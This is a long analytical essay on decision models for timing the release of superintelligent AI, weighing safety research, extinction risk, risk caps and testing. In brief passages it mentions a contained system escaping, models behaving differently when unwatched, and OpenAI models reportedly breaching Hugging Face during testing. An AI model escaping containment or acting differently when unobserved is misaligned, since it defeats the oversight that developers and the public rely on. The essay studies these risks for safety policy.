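|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.8 years |
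| 90% | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 1.1 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who recomputed the results for the online discussion of Bostrom's paper noticed the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

When progress is slow, a year of safety work lowers the risk by less than the share of the population that dies in that year. At a release risk of 20% and progress of 1% a year, a year's delay lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, while 2.5% of the population dies. When progress is very fast, each month of waiting is valuable, so the threshold is low, but the risk soon reaches it and little is left to gain from waiting. At intermediate rates, the work is productive enough to justify waiting but takes many years to finish. The case for a long delay therefore requires both a high starting risk and a belief that research will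 eventually lower it, so pessimism about safety research is not by itself a reason to favour one.

### Quality of life, impatience and risk aversion

Bostrom then changes what the decision-maker values. He discounts future years, assumes that life after a successful launch is better than life now, and allows for diminishing returns, so that ten extra years mean less to someone who already expects 1,390 than to someone who expects 30. The table shows these variants with safety progress of 20% a year.

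| What the decision-maker values | Release risk at launch | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 8.7% | 3.7 years | 7.8 years |
| Discounted, life twice as good after launch | 14.3% | 1.5 years | 5.6 years |
| Discounted, life ten times as good | 18.7% | 4 months | 4.4 years |
| Discounted, twice as good, with risk aversion | 11–12% | 2.7 years | 6.5 years |

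Better life after launch favours an earlier date, but only up to a point. As the quality of that life grows without limit, the threshold approaches (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r), which is 19.8% here (ρ is the discount rate). Near that limit, further improvement gives almost no extra reason to hurry, because it increases the losses from a failed launch and from delay in the same proportion.

Discounting can favor either a later or an earlier launch. If superintelligence only lengthens life, most of the benefit lies centuries away, so an impatient person cares less about it and waits longer. If it also makes life better, the improvement starts at launch, and an impatient person wants it sooner. When life after launch is twice as good, a 3% discount rate raises the threshold from 9.9% to 14.3%.

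To model risk aversion, Bostrom assumes that the utility of a life is proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics surveys. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. They wait about a year longer than a risk-neutral person before launching, but still accept a risk above 10%.

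The running example already resembles the case where life is better after launch, since its discount factor is 0.97 and a successful release doubles the yearly reward. If we raise its background risk from 0.5% to 2.5% to represent ordinary mortality, the threshold for full release after holding rises from 8.7% to about 16%. The developer then holds for one year instead of four.

Using an average death rate also obscures a conflict of interest between people with short and long life expectancies. With safety progress of 20% a year, a person who expects to live 10 more years has a threshold of 31% and would launch a system with a 20% risk today. A person who expects to live 60 more years has a threshold of 6.7% and would wait about five years. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer earlier dates, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving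 extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually mean launching sooner than if everyone counted equally.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The discussion so far has used a constant rate of safety progress. Bostrom thinks progress will speed up sharply once developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI) and can study it before deploying it. AGI is a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Until it exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. Progress then slows because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

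His multiphase model quantifies this burst. Once AGI exists, safety work cuts the release risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that. Nearly half of the risk is gone by the end of the first two periods, which together last 1.3 years. The model keeps the discounting, risk aversion and doubled quality of life from the previous variants.

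If AGI were available today and the third period brought progress of 5% a year, the best pause would be about four months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. After 6.3 years, a system that started at 80% would still have a release risk of about 32%. Launching it then would be optimal in the model, because another year of work would remove only 2% of the remaining risk.

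Waiting before AGI arrives is less efficient than pausing between its arrival and deployment. The same number of people die for each year of delay, whenever it happens, so it is better to delay when safety improves fastest. Suppose AGI is five years away by default and safety progress in those years is 10% a year. With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan would be to skip the five years entirely, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before deployment. With a starting risk of 80% or more, the best plan in this scenario is to use the full five years and then pause for another three to five.

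Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to pause before deploying it. (A further version, in which tests reveal how dangerous the system is, replaces the fixed pause with a policy that responds to the results.)

### Trading extinction risk for economic growth

Most of Bostrom's results depend on longer life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) starts with a different benefit, economic growth. Society can run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a yearly extinction risk h, and it can switch the AI off at any time, after which growth stops. As a Markov decision process, the state is the level of consumption, the actions are to run the AI or shut it down, and the question is how rich society should become before shutting it down.

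For simplicity, Jones lets society face the whole risk at the start and, if it survives, enjoy the final level of consumption from then on. Running the AI for T years then has a value proportional to

$$e^{-hT}\,u\big(c_0e^{gT}\big)$$

where c₀ is consumption today and u is the utility of a year at a given level of consumption. This is largest when

$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}=\frac{g}{h}$$

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about six today, according to American surveys. It rises as people get richer, because each further purchase improves their lives less and they lose more by dying. Society should run the AI until the value of a year of life reaches the ratio of growth to risk.

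With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, that ratio is ten. How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how fast the benefit of extra consumption diminishes, which economists describe with the curvature parameter γ.

| Utility of consumption | Years running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| More curved (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |
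| Still more curved (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% |

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable in exchange for enormous wealth. With γ = 2, the utility of a year can never exceed seven, compared with six today, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a modest risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2%, the ratio would be five, which is below today's value of life, so society should never switch the AI on, whichever of the three curves is correct.

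The results change when AI also lowers mortality. Jones considers an AI that brings unlimited consumption and halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If people discount their own future at 1% a year, the discounted length of a life rises from 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years to 1/(0.01 + 0.005) = 66.7 years. Society would then accept an extinction risk of about 25% for the longer lives alone. Extra years of life and extinction are both measured in lives, so the benefit does not shrink relative to the risk as people grow richer. Jones's model therefore supports Bostrom's conclusion only when AI extends life, or when people value consumption in an unusually open-ended way.

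### Adding ordinary growth and pauses

Houlden (2024) summarised Jones's paper for non-economists and extended its model. Jones assumes that the economy doesn't grow while the AI is off. Houlden lets it grow at 2% a year without AI and spreads the extinction risk over the years in which the AI runs. Growth without AI reduces what the AI adds and means that society would lose more in an extinction, so the best running time is shorter. With nearly logarithmic utility, growth of 10% a year under AI and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, it falls from 37 years to 15. With more curved utility, it is no longer worth running the AI at all.

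Houlden then allows society to pause before switching on an AI that produces 30% growth. He tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In the published results, the pause is beneficial only when utility is close to logarithmic and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. Otherwise, the value lost to the delay exceeds the value of the added safety. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%.

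Another calculation estimates the best length of pause when each year of pausing cuts the yearly risk by roughly 10% or 20%. The original table shows no pause for many settings, and Houlden concluded that pausing is worthwhile only if safety progress is fast and either returns diminish weakly or the discount rate is low. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had settled on a local optimum, a pause better than slightly shorter or longer ones, without checking whether a very different pause would be better still. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the table missed. The article still shows the original table, and the zeros in it are not reliable evidence against pausing.

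### The assumed life extension

Raising life expectancy after launch above 1,400 years barely changes the results of the timing model. With safety progress of 20% a year, an infinite lifespan would raise the threshold only from 9.8% to 10.1%. Several readers in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and one wrote, wrongly for this model, that a million or a billion years would have made immediate launch the answer in all but extreme cases. Lowering the figure can matter much more. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the threshold would be 3.4%, and the best delay from a starting risk of 20% would be eight years instead of three.

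Another reader objected that medicine might extend life without superintelligence, and that Bostrom treats this as a side calculation without estimating its likelihood. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a slower pace. He replies that such progress has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counts this as another reason to pause late rather than early. In the scenario of his multiphase model where AGI is already available, if the death rate fell to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI arrived, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 for a starting risk of 50%, but would not change for a starting risk of 20%. The objection still matters because his main results assume that only a launch can lower the death rate, and a reader who thinks a medical breakthrough is likely would have to average over both cases.

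The models also assume that everyone benefits. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom can stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A reader pointed out that, under this interpretation, a launch that killed 97% of humanity and let the other 3% live 1,400 years would pass the go/no-go test, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Bostrom discusses when the old and the poor would want a launch, but he places most other questions about who gains outside the scope of his paper.

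### The assumed safety gains after AGI arrives

One commenter called Bostrom's advice the "Tokyo Drift strategy", after a driver who accelerates towards a cliff and pulls the handbrake at the last second. Bostrom's answer, which is built into the multiphase model, is that researchers learn far more from the real system than from its predecessors, so time near the end is worth more than time now.

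That claim about research is plausible, but the assumed rates of 70% and 25% largely determine the results. The best pauses cluster at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, the dates at which the assumed rate of progress drops. The recommended pause would probably be longer if the productive period lasted three years, and there would be no reason to hurry towards that period if it never came.

The strategy also requires a developer to keep a very capable system safely contained while studying it. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during testing, before release. Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI is near. With AGI already available and a starting risk of 20%, doubling the yearly death rate to 5% would shorten the best pause from 1.3 years to about seven months. Adding an equal yearly chance that the contained system escapes and kills everyone would shorten it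 by the same amount. It would also weaken the case for arriving early, because safety work done with the system present would carry more risk.

### Badly implemented pauses

Bostrom warns that real pauses might go wrong. A pause that comes too early could leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Work could move to less careful countries or to military programmes. A temporary ban could also become permanent. If computing hardware kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended.

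A commenter dismissed most of this list as straw men, arguing for example that a pause in 2023 might have come too early but one in 2026 probably would not. Bostrom partly anticipates this complaint by distinguishing kinds of pause. A leading developer that uses some of its lead for extra precautions avoids most of these harms, because no new authority is needed and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium causes more of them, and a global prohibition is the most likely to become permanent. He also grants that even failed calls for a pause might increase funding for safety work.

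His equations include none of these harms, and he gives none of them a probability. They are reasons to examine how a particular pause would work, but we can't conclude from them that pausing does more harm than good.

### Who consents to the operation

Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that a solid majority of people should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all. A heart patient decides whether to have surgery, but nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. Haggstrom also doubts that the model captures what people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

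Jan Kulveit made a related point in the online discussion, and Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a choice regardless of who ought to make it. Bostrom added that he endorses the person-affecting view only as one part of a more plausible mixture of views. His reply answers the charge that he wants a planner to overrule the patient. It does less to address Haggstrom's main fear, that policymakers will take the paper as a guide to action. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to support acceleration, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

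## The argument for a fixed limit on risk

Haggstrom predicts that people would refuse a 1% chance of being killed by AI. An expected-value model can represent this refusal only as a very large penalty for catastrophe, which a large enough reward would still outweigh. Some of these people may believe that no benefit justifies a risk above a certain size. A Markov decision process can represent their view as a limit on the probability of catastrophe. The decision-maker discards every policy that exceeds the limit and picks the one with the highest reward from the rest.

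Aviation regulators already set fixed limits on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and this limit does not rise with the value of the trip. A regulator can also check whether a policy meets a fixed limit using only the probabilities, without the difficult task of estimating how valuable a successful release would be or how bad extinction would be.

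### The chance constraint

The most direct version is a chance constraint, an upper limit on the total probability of ever entering the catastrophe state. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, start from an MDP with absorbing failure states and define the risk of a policy as the probability that it ever reaches one of them. Given a limit Δ, the problem is

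$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t R_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{catastrophe ever happens}) \le \Delta$$

where π is a policy and R_t is the reward in year t. The objective discounts later years but the constraint does not, so a catastrophe in fifty years uses up as much of the limit as one tomorrow.

In the running example, suppose that the developer can only hold or release fully. If it holds for n years and then releases, the total probability of catastrophe is

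$$C(n) = 1-(1-m)^n\,\big[1-(1-s)^n p_0\big]$$

where p₀ is the starting release risk of 20%. Without a limit, the developer holds for four years. Under a limit of 8%, six years is just too short, because C(6) is 8.05%. Seven years gives 7.5%, so the developer waits seven years. Its expected value falls from 56.9 to 56.1, a loss of about 0.8, or 1.4%.

### The price implied by a limit

A developer with no fixed limit on risk but a positive catastrophe cost K would also wait longer than four years. The threshold formula for p* gives the range of K that leads to each waiting time.

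| Years held | Total probability of catastrophe | Expected value with K = 0 | Values of K that lead to this wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0% | 56.9 | 0 to 6 |
| 5 | 8.9% | 56.8 | 6 to 32 |
| 6 | 8.05% | 56.6 | 32 to 74 |
| 7 | 7.5% | 56.1 | 74 to 146 |
| 8 | 7.2% | 55.6 | 146 to 291 |
| 9 | 7.0% | 55.0 | 291 to 723 |
| 10 | 6.9% | 54.3 | 723 to about 23,000 |

The 8% limit therefore leads to the same policy as setting K, the loss from catastrophe, between about 74 and 146. A successful release is worth 66.7, so a developer who adopts this limit acts as if catastrophe were about one to two times as bad as success is good.

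The general reason for the match is simple. Suppose a policy maximises reward minus K times the probability of catastrophe. No other policy can have a higher reward and an equal or lower probability, because it would then have scored better. The policy is therefore also the best one under a limit equal to its own risk. (The match is looser when the Bellman equation discounts K, as it does here, since a late catastrophe then costs less but uses up just as much of the limit.)

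A fixed limit on risk and a fixed cost of catastrophe can lead to different decisions when the benefits of release change. Suppose a successful release is worth 4 a year instead of 2. A developer with K = 100 now waits five years instead of seven and accepts a total risk of 8.9%, while a developer with an 8% limit still waits seven. Supporters of a limit regard this as its main advantage, since a company that expects enormous profits cannot use them to justify more danger. An expected-value maximiser regards it as a mistake, because the developer with the limit ignores a doubling of the benefits.

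### When the best policy is random

For many objectives, as Suilen and colleagues explained, a decision-maker loses nothing by ignoring policies that choose actions at random. A chance constraint is an exception. The developer in the running example holds for a seventh year because releasing after six would exceed the limit by 0.05 percentage points. It can do better by holding for six years, then releasing with a probability of about 91% and otherwise holding for one more year. This brings the total risk to exactly 8% and raises the expected value from 56.1 to 56.5, which halves the expected value lost to the limit.

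Randomising helps whenever the limit falls between the risks of two deterministic policies and the riskier one has the higher reward. If the developer follows one policy with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q, the overall reward and risk are averages of the two policies' values with those weights, so the developer can choose q to make the risk equal the limit. Brázdil and colleagues use this by writing the choice of policy as a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums. The variables are the probabilities that each sequence of events occurs and that each action follows it. Solving such a program over every state is too slow for large problems, so their algorithm solves it over a small sampled tree of possible futures and uses a trained predictor to estimate outcomes beyond the tree. The algorithm handled MDPs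 with about 6.5 million states, but it does not formally guarantee that the resulting policy respects the limit.

A government could hardly tell the public that it had drawn lots over whether to release a dangerous system. It would not need to draw lots in this case, because the gap between 8.05% and 7.5% arises only from the model allowing one decision a year. If the release risk fell smoothly during the year, waiting about four weeks past the six-year mark would close the gap. Randomisation matters more where the available actions are few and far apart.

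### Safety first, reward second

A stricter approach is to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible and consider reward only afterwards. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, reviews several models of this kind. In these models, an agent such as a robot tries to reach a goal at the lowest cost but may enter a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable. One group minimises the probability of failure first, then minimises cost among the policies that achieve that minimum.

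Otsubo objects that these policies can be too conservative. In the running example, the lowest total probability of catastrophe is 6.9%, after ten years of holding. A developer who puts safety strictly first has to wait the full ten years, even though the tenth lowers the probability by only 0.05 percentage points and reduces value by 0.67 units. Otsubo therefore accepts any policy whose failure probability is below a chosen level and minimises cost among those. This is again a chance constraint, and the best policy is again a random mixture of deterministic ones. Another model in his review attaches a finite penalty to dead ends, but its users can't easily tell in advance what failure probability a given penalty will produce. The running example is small enough to tabulate the failure probability for each penalty, but in a large MDP users would have to find the penalty that gives the probability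 they want by trial and error.

Putting safety first is an example of a lexicographic objective, in which the second criterion matters only when policies tie on the first. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, define it for any two measures of how good a policy is, f and g, as maximising g among the policies that maximise f. For safety and average reward, they remove from the MDP every action that no safest policy would use, then optimise reward in what remains.

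Their test case is Frozen Lake, a standard problem in which a robot crosses slippery ice to reach a target without falling into a hole. The robot moves in its intended direction with probability 0.8 and slides to either side with probability 0.1 each. A standard software tool that maximised only the chance of arrival produced a route that took 345 steps on average, while other routes with the same chance of arrival took 34. The second objective was valuable because many policies tied on the first.

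In the deployment example, when the choice is between holding and full release, only a ten-year wait minimizes the risk of catastrophe. A lexicographic developer therefore waits ten years whether success is worth 2 a year or 2 million. Lexicographic objectives suit decisions in which several plans are equally safe, such as which of two harmless features to launch first, but they give little guidance when more safety requires more time.

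Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reverses the chance constraint. His regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe subject to limits on the services that customers lose and on how late any level of capability may arrive. With a loss limit equal to about two months of services, moving computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the probability without regulation is 25%. The regulator must choose an acceptable sacrifice instead of an acceptable chance of catastrophe, and the remaining risk may still be very high.

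### A monthly cap on AI companies

The AI Futures Project published its proposal for the United States in August 2026. It describes four ways for a government to slow the development of the most capable models:

- a temporary pause on improving them
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research
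- a cap on each company's risk, for example 1% existential risk a month, as judged by independent assessors with employee-level access

It considers the cap the best of the four if assessors can make it work, because the other three limit the pace of progress, which is only a rough stand-in for danger. Under a cap, a company can move faster by choosing a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model that has misbehaved.

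The 1% figure comes from the group's worked example, in which an eighteen-month push at full speed carries a 75% chance of losing control of AI. With the cap, the risk might fall to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. That is roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of development and the difficulty of making AI safe.

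The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a 1% monthly cap is very loose by the standards of aviation. It doubts that companies could meet even this cap, since new algorithms and training runs could change the danger within weeks. It also warns that companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and that a government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. At least one of the independent assessments that companies already allow, a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains no quantitative estimates of risk.

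### Gan's two promises

Gan asks whether a government could promise such a cap and also promise that development will not fall too far behind. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, he writes the hazard of catastrophe at time t as

$$\lambda(t)=\big[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\big]\,e^{-S}$$

F is the capability of the best model, which runs from 0 when AI fully automates coding to 1 when it dominates top experts, and Ḟ is the speed at which F rises. h(F) is the state risk, which comes from having a model of that capability for a month, and k(F) is the transition risk for each unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which multiplies both risks by e^(−S), so adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves them.

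Gan fits this equation to the AI Futures Project's worked example. He represents the 40% outcome by a twelve-month pause at the start, which determines how much protection a month of safety research must provide. He calls this amount of protection the fitted productivity and measures all other productivities relative to it. The cap is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, about 1.6% per company. The deadline allows every stage of capability to arrive up to twelve months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

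The ceiling then implies a minimum amount of safety learning. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state risk of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Researchers therefore need S to reach ln 57, or about 4.05, which means halving the risk 5.8 times. Raising the safety share from the usual 5% of computing power to 100% makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. Each halving then takes 2.9 months, so reaching the required S takes at least 17.2 months.

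The deadline leaves 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. At the fitted productivity of safety research, learning takes 17.2 months. Lower productivity would lengthen this proportionally, so at 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value learning would take all 30 months, and below that no policy can keep both promises. Even 0.57 would not be enough in practice, because the calculation puts all computing power into safety research and leaves none for developing the model.

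To find a sufficient level of productivity, Gan constructs a policy called learn-then-replay. For the first twelve months, the laboratory stops advancing capability and spends all its computing power on safety. It then follows the full-speed development path one year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then and keeps growing at the same rate, so repeating the original path takes 12.5% of the laboratory's computing power instead of 50%. The remaining 87.5% goes to safety research.

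The final model has to meet a stricter requirement than in the first calculation, because the laboratory is still advancing at full speed when it reaches that model. Transition risk doubles the hazard, so S has to reach 4.74 instead of 4.05. At 0.69 times the fitted productivity, the year of learning contributes 1.96 and the replay contributes 2.78, which add up to the required 4.74. Nobody has shown whether another policy would work when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value.

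Learn-then-replay has several variants, which differ in how long the laboratory learns first and how much computing power goes to customers afterwards.

| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Risk of catastrophe | Loss of services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | fails at the fitted productivity | 75% | none |
| Learn for 12 months, spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 8% at 0.69, 2% at 1 | 13% |
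| Learn for 12 months, usual safety share afterwards | 1.08 | 9% at 1 | 4.7% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, 40% to safety afterwards | 1 | 8% at 1 | 4.1% |

The policy that works at 0.69 leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed and the fitted productivity. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services and receive nothing for the first 30 months. If a regulator could show that productivity was at least the fitted value, the loss would drop to 4.1%. Research that measured how much protection safety work provides would therefore have a direct commercial benefit, since companies could keep the same promises while losing less of the value of their services.

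All these figures depend on judgments. The 75% and 40% were illustrations, and Gan chose the twelve-month pause to represent a regulatory regime that nobody has tried. Some results change little when the inputs change. Lowering the full-speed risk to 25%, 10% or 5% leaves 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged, provided the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, these values fall to 0.50 and 0.59, although the loss of services rises from 13% to 43%.

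A more important assumption is that early safety knowledge still protects later, stronger models. If half of that knowledge has become useless by then, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69. The policy would then fail even at the productivity the original example implied.

### A monthly limit is not a total limit

A ceiling on the hazard limits how fast risk accumulates but does much less to limit the total. Gan's ceiling of 0.0492 a month allows a total risk of up to 77% over 30 months. The total risk under learn-then-replay is far lower only because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that period. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be 42% within 18 months and 60% within 30.

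A monthly ceiling on risk can even rule out the safer of two plans. In the variant of Gan's scenario where a year-long pause should start in the tenth month, that pause leaves a 27% risk of catastrophe. It breaks a ceiling of 0.15 a month, because the risk from the final models is still too high despite the knowledge gained from the pause. The best pause that stays under the ceiling starts at month 13.5 and leaves a 32% risk.

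Weak safety research causes a related problem. Gan simulates a laboratory that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling and moves the freed computing power into safety. If safety research has a quarter of its fitted productivity, the laboratory needs 52 months of delay, and the moderate danger over those months adds up to a 95% risk, compared with 75% at full speed. This comparison rescales the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75% risk. With the original hazards, full speed already carries a 98% risk and the ceiling makes almost no difference. With fixed shares of computing power, productivity changes the risk but not the development dates.

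A limit on the total probability avoids these problems. Gan notes that a regulator could set a budget for cumulative hazard, although the budget would conflict with the deadline in the same way.

### Company thresholds limit capability

AI companies' own safety rules usually restrict what the company may do, rather than limiting the probability of catastrophe. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, classifies models by the severe harm they could make possible. Its highest level, Critical, covers models that could open up entirely new routes to such harm, and the company has to apply safeguards to them even during development. In an MDP, a rule like this removes certain actions from certain states.

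A company can test whether a model has reached a capability threshold, whereas nobody can observe a release risk of 4%. But one model can be much more dangerous than another that is equally capable, depending on their safeguards, who can use them and what they tend to do when nobody is watching. In the running example, seven years of safety work lower the release risk from 20% to 4.2% while the system's abilities stay the same. A rule based only on capability would allow its release in all of those years or in none. To decide when to release it, the company also has to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient, which means informally estimating p.

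A threshold that a company sets for itself also leaves open who should decide how much danger the public accepts. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that choices about the pace of AI should be made through democratic processes and not left to any one lab. That argument applies at least as strongly to the choice of Δ.

### Is the number arbitrary?

The mathematics does not favour a limit of 8% over 7% or 9%, but the choice matters. A limit of 8.1% would let the developer in the running example release a year earlier. An expected-value maximiser can also object that a policy with risk just above the limit is only slightly worse than one with risk just below it.

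The catastrophe cost K is no easier to defend than a risk limit, however, and a regulator who has to choose either one can use the other to check it. Someone who favors a 7% limit can see from the table that it implies a K of at least 291, more than four times the value of success, and reconsider. Setting K at 20 means accepting a total risk of 8.9%. The range of 74 to 146 for K is also wide enough that people who disagree about the value of humanity's survival could settle on the same limit.

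The AI Futures Project suggests tying the limit to the level of risk that the United States could achieve on its own if other countries regulated badly. The government would tighten the limit if China followed suit and relax it if China sped up. This gives the number a basis, but a limit that rises when safety becomes harder to achieve no longer expresses the original view that some risks are unacceptable whatever the circumstances.

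### Limits that nobody can meet

No policy can meet a 5% limit in the running example, because background risk keeps the total risk at about 6.9% or more, even if the developer may use limited release. After ten years of holding, background risk alone has reached 4.9%.

In Brázdil and colleagues' definition, if no policy meets the limit, the decision-maker chooses the policy with the highest reward among those that minimise risk. Under this rule, the developer waits ten years whenever the limit is below 6.9%. The rule ensures that there is always a policy to follow, but setting a limit that no policy can meet has the same effect as putting safety strictly first, with all the same drawbacks.

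Another response is to limit only the risk that the developer creates, on the grounds that it does not control wars or pandemics. A 5% limit on the release risk alone is feasible and again leads to a seven-year wait. But such a limit is safe only if the regulator also keeps track of the other risks, because tightening it can raise the total risk. A 1% limit means waiting 14 years, with a total risk of 7.6%. At 0.1%, the wait is 24 years and the total risk is 11.4%, higher than if the developer had maximised expected value.

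### Keeping to a limit over time

A developer that adopts an 8% risk limit today plans to wait seven years. Suppose it instead applies a new 8% limit each year to the remaining risk. After five safe years, the release risk is 6.6%, so it releases at once. Measured from the start, this policy has a total risk of 8.9%, which exceeds the original limit even though the developer met the limit it set each year.

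The solution is to count the risks the developer has already taken against the limit, even if no disaster followed. The algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues does this by updating the limit after each action. In the running example, six years of holding use up 2.96 of the original 8 percentage points. Dividing the remaining 5.04 by the 97% chance of getting this far without a disaster gives a limit of 5.19% on the risk from then on. Releasing at that point carries a 5.24% risk, which is over the limit, so the developer holds for a seventh year, as planned.

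This makes the policy consistent, but an expected-value maximiser will find it odd. A second developer that has just built a system with a release risk of 5.24% and has its own unused 8% limit may release immediately. The first developer, with an equally dangerous system and the same prospects, has to wait because of dangers it has already survived. The best action now depends on the remaining risk budget as well as the current release risk, so the modeller has to add that budget to the state.

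The limit can be defended as a promise to the public about the whole process, including the earlier dangers the public faced. To mean much, the promise has to cover more than one system, because a developer that met an 8% limit separately for each of ten successive systems could still have a 57% chance of causing a catastrophe.

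## The argument for learning before full release

So far, the developer in the running example has known that the release risk is 20% and that each year of safety work removes a fifth of it. Real developers don't know these figures. Someone with any of the earlier views about how bad catastrophe is could therefore object to a plan like "hold for four years, then release", because it fixes the release date before the evidence arrives. Someone who objects for this reason would instead choose a policy that specifies an action for each possible finding, and would value an action partly for what it reveals.

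### Beliefs as states

In a partially observed MDP (POMDP), the decision-maker cannot see the true state and sees only evidence that is more likely in some states than in others. The decision-maker therefore keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, and updates it with Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state would have produced the evidence, then rescales the results to sum to one. The belief contains everything useful in the past evidence, so the modeller can treat it as the state of an ordinary MDP and solve the Bellman equation as before.

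Suppose the release risk is either 2% or 38%, and the developer considers the two equally likely. The mean is 20%, as in the running example. The developer has a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its release risk, so the safer system passes 98% of the time and the more dangerous one 62%. Let q be the probability that the system is the dangerous one. After a pass, it becomes

$$q' = \frac{0.62\,q}{0.62\,q+0.98\,(1-q)}$$

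If q starts at 50%, a pass lowers it to 39% and the mean risk to about 16%, while a failure raises q to 95% and the mean risk to about 36%. One failure outweighs six passes because the dangerous system is 19 times as likely as the safe one to fail, but the safe one is only 1.6 times as likely as the dangerous one to pass.

The test is useful because the developer can respond differently to a pass and a failure. It doesn't make the system any safer. A pass has a probability of 80% and a failure 20%, and the average of the two updated means, weighted by these probabilities, is still 20%.

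A year of limited release without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence. If the yearly catastrophe risk is 0.15p, the safer system has a 99.7% chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe, and the more dangerous one has a 94.3% chance. A year without a catastrophe therefore lowers the mean of p only from 20% to 19.5%. With no other evidence, it would take 27 such years to bring the mean below the 8.7% threshold for full release.

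### What evidence is worth

If no evidence will ever arrive, uncertainty about the starting risk does not affect the choice between holding and full release. The expected value of any fixed wait depends only on the mean risk, so the developer holds for four years and expects a value of 56.9, just as it would if it knew the risk was 20%.

If the developer could find out which system it had, it would release the safer one immediately and hold the more dangerous one for seven years. This would raise its expected value to 59.8, so perfect information is worth about 2.8 units of reward, or almost three years of the reward from holding.

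A single test today achieves only a small part of this. The developer waits three years after a pass and seven after a failure, which raises the expected value by 0.3. Four independent tests raise it by about 1.6. The system has a 54% chance of passing all four, in which case the mean risk drops to 7.0% and the developer releases at once. If the system fails any of them, the developer waits six or seven years. With the four tests, the average wait is three years instead of four, and the mean risk at release is 7.5% instead of 8.2%.

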